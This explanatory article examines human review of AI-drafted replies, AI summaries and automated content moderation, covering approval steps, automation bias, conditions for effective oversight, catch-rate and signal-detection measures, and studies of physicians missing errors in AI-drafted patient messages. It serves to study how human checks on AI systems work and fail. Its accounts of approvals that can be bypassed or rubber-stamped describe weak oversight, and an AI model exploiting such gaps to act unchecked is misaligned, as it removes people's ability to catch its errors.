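# Human oversight of AI-generated summaries, suggested replies and content moderation

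## How the three features work and where a person checks them

Human oversight of AI output means a person checks what an AI system produces and can change or stop it. Three everyday features depend on such checks. Mail and messaging programs suggest or draft replies. Office and medical software summarises email threads, meetings and consultations. Social media platforms use models to find posts that may break a rule. A person then sends the reply, signs the note or decides whether the post breaks the rule.

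An *AI draft* is text that a model has written for a person to review before anyone uses it. An *AI flag* is a model's signal that content may break a rule. An *accept-or-reject control* is an interface that shows an AI output and prompts the user to use, change or discard it. A product has an *approval step* if the software sends, saves or enforces nothing until a person agrees. Many products have no such step. A simple way to check is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

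### Replies: from three buttons to whole drafts

*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) uses the example email "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" to show how Google's feature of the same name worked in Inbox, a mail app that Google has since closed. Google had found that about a quarter of email replies were 20 words or fewer, short enough to offer ready-made.

The software first estimated how likely the recipient was to answer the message from a phone. It suggested replies only if the estimate passed a *threshold*, a cut-off that determines how the software treats an item. Only about 11% of messages passed, and newsletters, for example, were meant to fall below the threshold. For each message that passed, a neural network trained on past emails and their answers picked the most likely replies from a fixed list of permitted ones. The software then removed replies that repeated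 another's meaning. If the top candidates included an acceptance but no refusal, it put a refusal in third place.

The recipient of the meeting question saw three buttons: "Sure, I'll be there.", "Yes, I can." and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." The recipient could choose a complete reply with one tap. If they ignored all three, no reply went out.

Kannan and colleagues forced the system to include a refusal because the network otherwise strongly favoured positive answers, and they wanted "to give the user a real choice". Of the suggestions users chose, 20% came from the third position, which usually held the contrasting answer. When Google switched off the rules that kept the three options different, clicks fell by about 7.5% in relative terms.

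People had also checked the replies before any user saw them. Google built the permitted list from the most frequent sentences in its users' mail. Software grouped these sentences by meaning, and human raters confirmed that replies belonged in their groups. *EnronSR* (Shay, Davidson and Grinberg, 2024) compared the replies Gmail suggested for old emails from the energy company Enron with those its employees had written. It described Smart Reply's output as common and safe by design because the replies were selected and checked in this way.

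Smart Reply soon assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox. *I Can't Reply with That* (Robertson, Olteanu and colleagues, 2021) later gave that figure as a public estimate for all emails on major services such as Gmail and Outlook, a far larger claim than Google's.

The three-button format lasted for years. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a new way of picking replies that kept the threshold and, typically, the three options. According to Shay and colleagues, Facebook Messenger, LinkedIn, Uber's app and Android all adopted similar features. Google also added Smart Compose, which suggests an ending for a sentence while the user is typing it.

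Large language models then made the fixed list unnecessary. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*, found nearly the same design in the mobile apps of Gmail, Outlook, Superhuman and Shortwave. The user opens a pop-up, types a short instruction and reads the reply the model generates. A button then places the reply in the draft, where the user can edit it before sending. The pop-up covers the incoming email, so the user has to remember the email while judging the reply.

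The move to whole drafts also changed who checks the text. The older suggested replies could be tactless or irrelevant, but Google had screened the list of common phrases they came from. A generated draft can contain a date, a price or a promise that nobody has seen before, and only the sender is in a position to notice if it is wrong.

### What mail and messaging products offer in late 2026

Suggested Replies is Gmail's current successor to the three buttons. Google's January 2026 announcement, *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, uses the example of an aunt who asks whether to bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. Gmail drafts an answer in the user's style, and the user refines and approves it. The suggestions appear at the bottom of the email thread, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*.

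A separate tool, Help me write, drafts an email from an instruction. Since May it has been able to add details from the user's files and earlier messages, according to Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026). This saves the user a search but adds facts that need checking. Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026) announced that users can also revise a draft with instructions in their own words and undo the result.

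On 10 November 2026 Google (2026) began extending a non-personalised version of Help me write, along with automatic thread summaries, to all adult users of Workspace, its suite for schools and businesses. Both are on by default, but users and administrators can switch them off. Fortune (2026) reported an internal Google figure that 70% of enterprise users of Help me write in Gmail or Google Docs accepted the tool's suggestion. The figure doesn't measure how carefully people read a draft before accepting it, or whether they read it at all.

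Microsoft's Outlook has made a similar change. *Copilot in Outlook* (Vargas, 2026) described an assistant that writes directly in the message window, asks about goal and tone, and updates the text as the user answers. Another version, released first to early-access customers, lets the user request an email and send it without leaving Microsoft's chat window. In July, La Verdad Noticias reported that WhatsApp lets users create replies with Meta's AI (*WhatsApp permite crear respuestas con inteligencia artificial*, 2026).

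Google may be preparing to let its Gemini model do more of the work in Gmail. Gangwar (2026), in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, found unreleased text in the Gmail app for tasks that Gemini would carry out by itself and then mark "Ready for review". Gemini would apparently wait for confirmation before sending any email. Features found this way are sometimes never released.

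### A summary of a consultation or an email thread

A doctor who uses an AI scribe records the consultation. Speech recognition turns the conversation into a transcript, and a language model condenses it into a clinical note with the patient's history, the findings and the plan. The doctor sees the note, edits it if necessary and signs it. In a product with an approval step, the note stays a draft until the doctor signs it. Colleagues who were not in the room will then treat the signed note as a record of the consultation.

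Such a note can go wrong in two main ways. An *omission* is something important in the source that the summary leaves out, such as the patient's remark that penicillin once gave them a rash. *Invented content* is something in the summary with no basis in the source, such as an examination the doctor never carried out. A doctor who reads the draft carefully has a fair chance of noticing the invented examination. The missing allergy is harder to notice because nothing in the draft reminds the doctor of it.

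Email summaries usually have no approval step. When a user opens a thread with dozens of replies, Gmail places a summary of the key points at the top. Once the user has read the summary, they believe what it says and may act on it. To check it, they have to read the thread, which is the work the feature is meant to save.

An organiser may correct a meeting summary before passing it round. If the software instead sends the summary to every participant when the call ends, any correction comes after people have read the original.

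### A post that a model flags

On a social media platform, a model gives a new post a score that estimates how likely it is to break a particular rule, such as the ban on inciting violence. Platforms commonly set two thresholds. The software removes posts that score above the upper one and leaves up posts that score below the lower one. Posts in between go into a *review queue*, the ordered list of flagged items waiting for a human moderator. These thresholds determine how many posts moderators review and which mistakes they can see.

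The moderator sees the post, the rule it may have broken and often some context, and then decides whether the post stays up. If no moderator gets to it, the post may remain visible or be hidden, depending on the platform's default. If the software has already removed the post and no moderator acts, it stays down unless its author objects. An *appeal* is a request by an affected person to have a moderation decision looked at again.

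One case that reached Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews some of the company's decisions, went through several layers of this process. In May 2023, during a political crisis in Pakistan, a politician told parliament that public officials, himself included, should be hanged. A news outlet posted the speech on Facebook, where users shared it about 20,000 times. Meta's automated systems flagged the video 45 times as possible incitement. Two human reviewers then disagreed about whether it broke the rules, and policy specialists decided that it did not. Meta referred the case to the Board, which agreed in 2024 that the video should stay up. Few posts get this much attention. Meta ranks flagged posts by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, so a less widely shared post may wait much longer.

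The model can flag an acceptable post (a *false positive*) or miss a harmful one (a *false negative*). A moderator who works through the queue can correct false positives, but false negatives mostly never enter it, so somebody has to find them another way, for example through user reports. A mistaken flag can also do more harm than a needless reply suggestion in email. It can lead to somebody losing their post or account, whereas an unused suggestion barely inconveniences the reader, which is why Kannan and colleagues thought it might be worth showing slightly too many.

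### Four positions for the person

The same product can place a person at any of four points, and some products use several at once.

Under the strictest arrangement, a person approves each output before it takes effect. Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft assistant that carries out office tasks, works this way when it sends email. Microsoft's *Explore how Cowork works* describes a dialog that shows the full message with Send and Cancel buttons, and the task pauses until the user chooses. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (August 2026 version) extends approval to payments, sending personal information to outside websites and changing accounts. It also states: "You are responsible for actions Copilot takes on your behalf."

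Even here, one approval can cover many actions. The June version of the same help page, Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* (2026), said that Cowork would not act without approval, but it also listed an "Always allow" option that skips the prompt for similar actions in the rest of the conversation. The August version no longer lists that option, though *Explore how Cowork works* does. According to the August version, a user can give the necessary approvals while setting up a recurring task, which can then run unattended. The user has then approved a kind of message and may never see the individual messages.

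Alternatively, a person may handle only uncertain cases, as a moderator does when the software settles the clear posts alone and passes on the doubtful ones. This saves a great deal of labour, but it relies on the model being uncertain when it is wrong, because a confident mistake never reaches the moderator.

In correction afterwards, the output takes effect first, and a person can then undo it. Outlook's calendar assistant, for example, follows standing instructions. One example from Vargas is "Always accept meetings from my manager if I am free." Copilot answers the invitation and keeps the user informed, and the meeting stays accepted if the user does nothing. Appeals against automated removals work the same way, except that the affected person has to start the process.

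Sample audits check the system more than any single output. A hospital might compare 50 signed notes a month with their recordings, or a platform might recheck a random selection of posts, including ones the model never flagged. An audit comes too late for most of the people involved, but it can reveal how often the model is wrong, including the false negatives and omissions that people in the other positions tend to miss.

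In its 2019 ethics guidelines, the European Commission's expert group on AI used *human in the loop* for a person who can intervene in every decision cycle, and *human on the loop* for one who intervenes in the design and monitors the system as it runs. By these definitions, someone who approves each output is in the loop, while someone who corrects results afterwards or audits samples is on the loop. A moderator who handles uncertain cases is in the loop only for the posts in the queue, so a platform that describes its moderation as "human in the loop" may be describing a small part of it. A person in either position may still lack the power, information, time or motive to correct the AI.

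### Automation bias and complacency

The worry that people will stop checking is older than language models. It comes from aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where automation took over routine work and left pilots and operators to watch for faults. Researchers there distinguished complacency from automation bias. *Complacency* means monitoring a usually reliable system less often than one should. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available information contradicts it. It can lead someone to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a real fault because no alarm sounded. In a 2010 review of this research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated the two as overlapping problems of attention. Complacency appeared mainly when people had other tasks competing for their attention, as people clearing an inbox or a review queue usually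 do. Both problems affected experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias.

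## What makes a human check meaningful

Automation bias is a problem for the usual argument in favour of an approval step. Spelled out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The person sees the AI's output before it takes effect.
2. The person can tell when the output is wrong.
3. The person has the power and the time to change it.
4. The person cares enough to do so.
5. Therefore the person stops the AI's errors.

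The *catch rate* is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects or rejects. A reviewer catches a wrong output only if they look at it, recognise the mistake, are able to fix it and take the trouble to do so. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have. The catch rate is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so about a third of the errors get through even though no single step fails often. If any step never happens, the catch rate is zero.

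Sometimes the person never sees the output, as with posts that software removes on its own or messages that Copilot sends under a recurring task. Someone can also send a draft without reading it. Or the person reads the output carefully and still can't tell that it is wrong, as when a doctor reviews an AI-written note that leaves out a penicillin allergy. To find the omission, the doctor might have to go back to the recording. An output's *verification cost* is the time and effort needed to check whether it is right. If checking a note takes as long as writing one, the AI scribe saves the doctor no time.

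A person may also recognise a mistake but be unable to correct it. A moderator might only have authority to recommend a decision, or have 30 seconds to judge a ten-minute video. Someone with enough authority and time may have little desire to use them, for instance because their manager counts the cases they close per hour. An approval step alone does little to ensure that reviewers have the authority, time and motivation to correct mistakes.

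### Published conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turned a similar list into a definition. They took the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and set four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

*Causal power* is the ability to change the system or its effects. An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken or the workplace ignores objections by default. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. This can include social and cultural knowledge, which a moderator may need to tell a threat from a joke.

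*Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. People can lose it when they are exhausted or when the work is so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind would wander. The usual argument for approval doesn't include self-control as a separate premise, but a knowledgeable, well-meaning moderator can still lose concentration after several hundred harmless posts. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview while also guarding against unfair AI rankings. These aims can conflict. Someone answering email faces a milder conflict between wanting to send an accurate reply and wanting to empty their inbox.

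A measure meant to help with one condition can weaken another. Having to justify their decisions may make people pay more attention. But if they must file a report whenever they override the AI, they may accept a doubtful output to avoid the paperwork.

According to Sterz and colleagues, causal power, epistemic access and self-control also make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Microsoft states that users are responsible for what Copilot does on their behalf. By this standard, users are morally responsible only to the extent that they could know what Copilot was doing and stop it. Legal responsibility may follow other rules.

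*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds on these conditions and divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor successfully, a person must have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The doctor with the AI scribe must be able to access the transcript, spot the remark about penicillin and realise that it belongs in the note. To intervene, the person needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is practical in the circumstances.

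Gaube and colleagues also place more weight on the organisation around the reviewer. When they applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that each would leave the checking to the other. They describe oversight as a deliberate arrangement in which somebody assigns the role and trains the person who fills it. Most people who use a drafting tool in their private email have had no such training, and they become reviewers simply by being offered a draft.

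Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by the overseer's situation, whereas Gaube and colleagues assess it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. The European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), likewise looks for a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". The choice of definition affects how one would test a product. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that checklists are simple but may not work, while experiments in many different settings are expensive. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has an override button and a training certificate, but only a test can show whether they catch errors. *Meaningful oversight* requires that the person has the power, information, time and motive to correct the AI, and does so when it is wrong.

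### Reasons for involving a person besides catching errors

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles for a human in an automated decision. The person may correct the system, take over when it breaks down, give reasons for its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected or carry responsibility. They may also slow the process down, help users deal with the system, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or simply show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect this last role is common.

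Correction includes fixing factual mistakes and adjusting output that is sound in general but doesn't fit a particular case. A program that estimates the risk of an operation may reasonably assume that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions can adjust the estimate.

Michigan's unemployment agency often wrongly accused people of fraud, even when a person had reviewed the case. Its MIDAS software could make an accusation and begin taking money from someone's wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of the accusations made without human review were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The reviewers probably helped, although this was not a controlled experiment and the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest. They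 still approved accusations against a great many innocent people.

The argument from *dignity* is that an automated decision about something important treats a person as an object. In the strong version of this argument, a human decision is more respectful simply because a human makes it. In a weaker version, the respect depends on what the human does, such as listening to the person's circumstances or giving them a chance to object. *Legitimacy* depends partly on reasons, because people may find a decision easier to accept or challenge if somebody can explain it. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved, although the source of the data mattered much more. They also warn that a human can make a decision look legitimate while offering only an after-the-fact excuse.

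The catch rate doesn't measure these benefits. When a moderator reads a user's explanation and confirms that a post should stay down, the moderator corrects nothing, but the user gets a hearing. *Rubber-stamping* (approving AI outputs without examining them) removes that benefit too, at least on the weaker view of dignity.

Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold the human *accountable* if that person has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Otherwise the person may become what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a technical system and so protects the people who built or bought it.

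One example is the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. Its captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual mode without knowing that this removed safeguards. The display indicated which station was steering in type so small that two helmsmen missed it. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to installing a modified version of the system on its destroyers.

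### Green's case against oversight policies

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks that promising human review can do harm even before a system fails. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, and cites evidence that people mostly can't provide the protection these documents expect. If so, requiring human review gives officials and the public a false sense of security. Agencies can adopt systems that they would otherwise have to improve or reject, and front-line workers take the blame when those systems fail.

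Green gives two examples from police use of facial recognition. Officers in London judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the police leadership and the vendors chose to use such a system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

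Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this evidence and still reject the conclusion. An unreliable reviewer is still useful if they prevent more harm than they cause. Michigan's reviewers may have met that standard despite their many errors. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Sterz and colleagues point to other cases where operators spotted errors, and to growing knowledge of what helps them do so. On this view, weak oversight is a reason to improve and test it.

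The value of a human check depends largely on what would have happened without it. If an agency would have used the software anyway, even a mediocre reviewer may be an improvement. But if the agency could introduce the software only by promising human review, the fairer comparison is with not using the software at all. Green adds that perfect error-checking would still leave some injustices in place, such as the expansion of surveillance.

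The two sides disagree less about what to do. Green proposes that agencies write a justification for using an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and then seek public approval. Green considers it an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight. The reply therefore rebuts the claim that human review is useless, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to untested review.

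### Why acceptance and edit rates mislead

Some official guidance treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the human isn't really deciding, but Green shows that frequent disagreement isn't a sign of good oversight either. American judges often override risk-assessment tools, and in several places they have done so to detain people the tool recommended releasing. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

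The figures that software companies can easily collect have the same problem. Acceptance rates, such as the 70% reported for Gmail and Google Docs, don't show whether people read the drafts. People edit drafts for many reasons, so a high *edit rate* (the share of drafts that people change) is less reassuring than it looks.

Suppose an AI writes 1,000 drafts for a customer service employee, and 30 contain a serious mistake such as a wrong refund amount. The employee changes the greeting or tone of 600 drafts and corrects 10 of the 30 mistakes. The edit rate is between 60% and 61%, depending on how many of the corrected drafts were also restyled, but the catch rate is only 33%. Twenty wrong messages still go out, which is 2% of the total.

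A manager who looks only at the edit rate would think the employee was conscientious. A colleague who corrected all 30 mistakes and changed nothing else would have an edit rate of 3% and look careless.

Overall accuracy is not much more helpful, because when errors are rare it is high even if nobody checks anything. If the employee had approved every message unread, 97% would have been right. With the employee's corrections, 98% were right, assuming the restyling introduced no new mistakes.

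The catch rate is harder to measure because someone has to check independently which drafts were wrong. In this example, a monthly audit of 50 drafts would contain one or two mistakes on average, far too few to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. An auditor would need to check about 1,000 drafts to find 30 mistakes.

### Separating skill from suspicion

A high catch rate can mislead, since a reviewer who rejected every draft would catch every error. *Signal detection theory*, a method from the study of perception, also counts *false alarms*, which here are sound drafts that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes in substance. It then separates *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from the *criterion*, the amount of evidence a person wants before rejecting something. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied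 this approach to people looking for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) sets out the standard formulas. If H is the catch rate and F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer rejects, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and about 84% becomes 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling wrong outputs from right ones, and a higher c means they are less inclined to reject any output, right or wrong. Changes that affect only the style don't count.

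Suppose the customer service employee also wrongly changes 10 of the 970 sound drafts. The table compares this employee with two others who each catch 20 errors.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 30) | Sound drafts rejected (of 970) | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The employee | 10 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Equally skilled but more suspicious | 20 | 71 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Better at spotting errors | 20 | 10 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

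The suspicious reviewer catches ten more errors than the employee but also makes 61 more needless rejections. The skilled reviewer catches the same ten without adding any needless rejections. A company that measured only the catch rate would think the two reviewers equally good.

Access to the original recording could improve a doctor's sensitivity. A rule that requires a report after every override would be more likely to shift the criterion, because it makes rejecting the AI's output more work without making errors easier to see. The layout of an AI tool can also shift the criterion. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared two ways for an AI to support a decision and argued that equal accuracy can hide a difference in how much evidence people require. Subject expertise did not protect people from this effect.

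The best criterion for rejecting a draft depends on how common errors are and how bad a missed error is compared with a needless rejection. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula that starts with the ratio of right outputs to wrong ones, which is 970 to 30, or about 32 to 1, in the example. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the employee should reject a draft only when what they notice is at least 32 times as likely in a wrong draft as in a sound one. If a missed error is 32 times worse than a needless rejection, even slight evidence of an error is enough to reject the draft.

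It is sensible for reviewers to be somewhat lenient with a reliable AI, but leniency becomes dangerous when the rare mistakes are serious, such as an allergy missing from a patient's summary.

### The gap between experiments and real work

Signal detection analysis requires knowing which outputs are wrong, so researchers usually have to set up the task themselves. They may include far more errors than people meet at work so that they have enough to count. If half the outputs in an experiment are wrong, participants have good reason to be more suspicious than an employee reviewing 1,000 mostly sound drafts. Participants may also know that their whole task is to find mistakes.

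Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that most research on overseeing AI was either conceptual or consisted of controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Few studies looked at how people oversee AI in their jobs.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers who regularly use AI agents to write code. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it as it ran and reviewed the finished code. But they found AI-written code hard to review, and some treated passing automated tests as a guarantee that it was correct. The researchers concluded that developers settle for "efficient, not perfect, oversight". Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were fairly experienced with such tools. People with less experience probably find oversight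 harder. Interviews can reveal shortcuts like these, which an artificial task might never prompt, but they can't measure what share of errors people catch.

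## Whether people read AI-drafted replies before sending them

Doctors' replies to patients are a useful test of human oversight because researchers have studied them both in everyday work and in an experiment where the errors were known. Many American patients can write to their doctor through a *patient portal*, a secure website linked to their medical record. They sent an average of 2.50 portal messages each in 2025, up from 0.99 in 2020, according to HealthDay's *Patient Portals Now Routine Part of Health Care* (2026). Hospitals have adopted AI-drafted replies partly to cope with the extra work.

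### From the patient's message to the reply

Most of the research concerns a drafting feature in Epic, a widely used electronic health record system. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe how it worked at a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. The software sorted each incoming message into one of four categories (general questions, test results, medications and paperwork), each with its own instructions for the model. GPT-4 then wrote a draft using those instructions, the patient's message and details from the record, such as age, allergies, current medication and future appointments. The doctor saw the message and the draft together and could start from either the draft or a blank reply, but the software did not let the doctor send the draft immediately.

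The University of California San Diego introduced a similar system in 2023. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues report in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (2024) that a draft usually appeared within a minute of the patient's message. The system offered two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply".

This design has an approval step. WashU IT states that at Washington University in St. Louis and its partner BJC, a member of the care team always reviews, edits or discards the draft. The software can require somebody to press Send, but it cannot ensure that they have reviewed the text.

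By default, San Diego's messages ended with a statement that part of the message "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the named physician. In an example that Tai-Seale and colleagues reproduce, this statement already appears in the draft, before anyone had reviewed or edited it. If a physician sent the draft unread, the patient would still have been told that the physician had reviewed it. Such assurances have since become legally important in California, where a rule on AI disclaimers exempts messages that a licensed professional has reviewed.

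### Four faulty drafts and 20 physicians

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested whether physicians would catch serious mistakes. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a simulation, each physician reviewed and edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors.

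Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third did not treat a patient's possible signs of a blood clot as urgent. The fourth was a reply about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days if untreated. It gave only general advice about stomach viruses.

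According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Five noticed the problem with the child's diagnosis, and one corrected all four drafts. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the errors.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without editing it. Since 13 to 15 missed each error, at least four physicians per draft, and perhaps as many as eight, edited the text but left the error in.

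Of the 20 physicians, 19 found the drafts helpful, 18 trusted them, 16 felt that they reduced their mental workload and 15 considered them safe to use. Only one physician had avoided sending a reply containing one of the errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had sent one. Their sense of safety was therefore poor evidence of how well they were checking the drafts.

The study covered only twenty physicians and four errors, and physicians may take more care when a real child might be ill. Everyone in the study worked from AI drafts, so it can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis and sent bad advice if they had written the reply themselves.

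The task was probably easier than real work in other ways, as is common in such experiments, because the physicians knew they were supposed to review and edit, and more than a fifth of the drafts contained a significant error. Even so, Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts made the physicians less vigilant.

### Most drafts go unused

Clinicians seem far more cautious in studies of working clinics. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 American studies, seven of which observed AI drafting in live record systems. Clinicians in those seven studies used, on average, no more than about a fifth of the drafts, although use varied over time.

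Later studies found a wider range. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the activity logs of 75 healthcare professionals in New York over ten months. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) followed 323 clinicians and support staff across 13 specialties. The table shows how often staff used a draft in these studies, in Groningen and in three of the pilots Hu and colleagues reviewed.

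| Setting | Source | Drafts used |
|---|---|---:|
| 119 nurses, medical assistants, physicians and other clinicians | Hu and colleagues | 12% |
| 27 physicians, with 17 nurses added later | Hu and colleagues | 17.5%, later 35.8% |
| 75 healthcare professionals in New York | *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* | 19.4% |
| 162 clinicians and clinical staff in primary care and gastroenterology | Hu and colleagues | 20% |
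| 323 clinicians and support staff | *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* | 38% |
| 100 physicians in Groningen | Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 58% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable because some researchers counted every draft the software produced, while Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues counted only messages that physicians answered. In New York, the software wrote drafts for all messages, including the 80% that received no reply, and a draft goes unused when the message needs no answer.

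The high figure from Groningen also overstates how much the physicians relied on the AI. They clicked to start from the draft for 529 of 919 replies, but in 302 of those the final text had less than a 10% word match with the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suspected that some physicians had clicked the wrong button. The other 227 replies, a quarter of all 919, kept a substantial part of the draft, typically 86% of its words.

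In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, only 2.6% of the AI drafts were sent with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. The review found low use in real clinics and a near-universal need for clinicians to edit drafts before sending them.

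Some of these edits substantially changed the content. In one San Diego case, a patient had written about knee and elbow pain, and the AI draft raised the possibility of an x-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept only the opening sentence, explained that an x-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow, and said they would prefer to examine it first.

Another draft included an offer to prescribe a higher dose of a weight-loss drug, along with a recommendation to make an appointment to discuss the change. The physician replaced the offer with a question about the dose and its side effects. The draft also included a promise that the physician would check the patient's records to see whether more tests were needed. The physician had already checked them, and told the patient that none seemed necessary. The physician barely changed the greeting about the Fourth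 of July weekend and the good wishes for a trip to Thailand. These two examples show that physicians can catch an inappropriate offer or a false promise in a draft, but not how often they do.

### Discarding a draft as a form of checking

Low use of drafts is compatible with a poor rate of catching errors because clinicians in a real clinic first decide whether to use a draft at all, a decision the physicians in Biro's study did not face. Ignoring a bad draft keeps its errors from reaching the patient just as surely as correcting them.

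*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI checker that looked for 59 kinds of error, from a wrong patient name to a missed emergency. To help it judge a draft, the researchers gave it up to five earlier replies to similar messages. They applied it to 1,570 drafts from Stanford, of which clinicians had used 132.

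The checker found 36 errors in the used drafts (0.27 per draft) and 989 in the discarded ones (0.69 per draft). If clinicians had picked their 132 drafts at random, those drafts would probably have contained about 86 errors. Their choices therefore seem to have avoided more than half of the errors.

If these clinicians then caught a third of the remaining 36 errors while editing, as Biro's physicians did, they would remove 12 more, and 24 would reach patients. Choosing among drafts would then have prevented about four times as many errors as editing them. This is only a rough illustration, because the two studies counted different kinds of error and Chen and colleagues examined the drafts rather than the replies patients received. The clinicians may have corrected more or fewer than 12 errors.

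The checker was unreliable. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts, and the checker found only 58% of the specific errors that the physician had identified. Fewer than half of its error labels matched the physician's. Clinicians probably still tended to choose better drafts, since the gap is large and some of the drafts they discarded had obvious faults. Discarded drafts left part of the patient's question unanswered, lacked empathy, used the wrong name or contained information about another patient more often than the ones they used.

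Subtler mistakes, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, leaving out advice on when to seek help and not considering other diagnoses, were relatively more common in the drafts that clinicians used. The differences were about one percentage point or less, and 36 errors are too few to rule out chance. But the pattern makes sense, because a clinician can spot a wrong name more easily than a missing warning in a polite and relevant answer.

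Biro's most dangerous drafts were of this kind. General advice about stomach viruses may look like a suitable reply to a parent whose child is vomiting. The physician has to diagnose the child from the parent's message, instead of judging whether the draft reads well, to see what is wrong. Choosing among drafts therefore protects patients less from these omissions than the overall error figures suggest.

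### Reading a draft and letting it stand

Doctors may also read a draft, notice that they disagree with it and send it anyway. *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports this among nine eye surgeons at two branches of an Indian hospital. The surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery by writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or telling the AI how to change its draft. Each question was answered in all three ways, with different surgeons each time.

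When they could edit the text directly, the surgeons changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). One surgeon said a draft told patients to wait one week before washing their hair, whereas the surgeon would have said two. The surgeon had the knowledge and authority to correct the advice, but set a high bar for corrections and left it alone because it was "not completely wrong".

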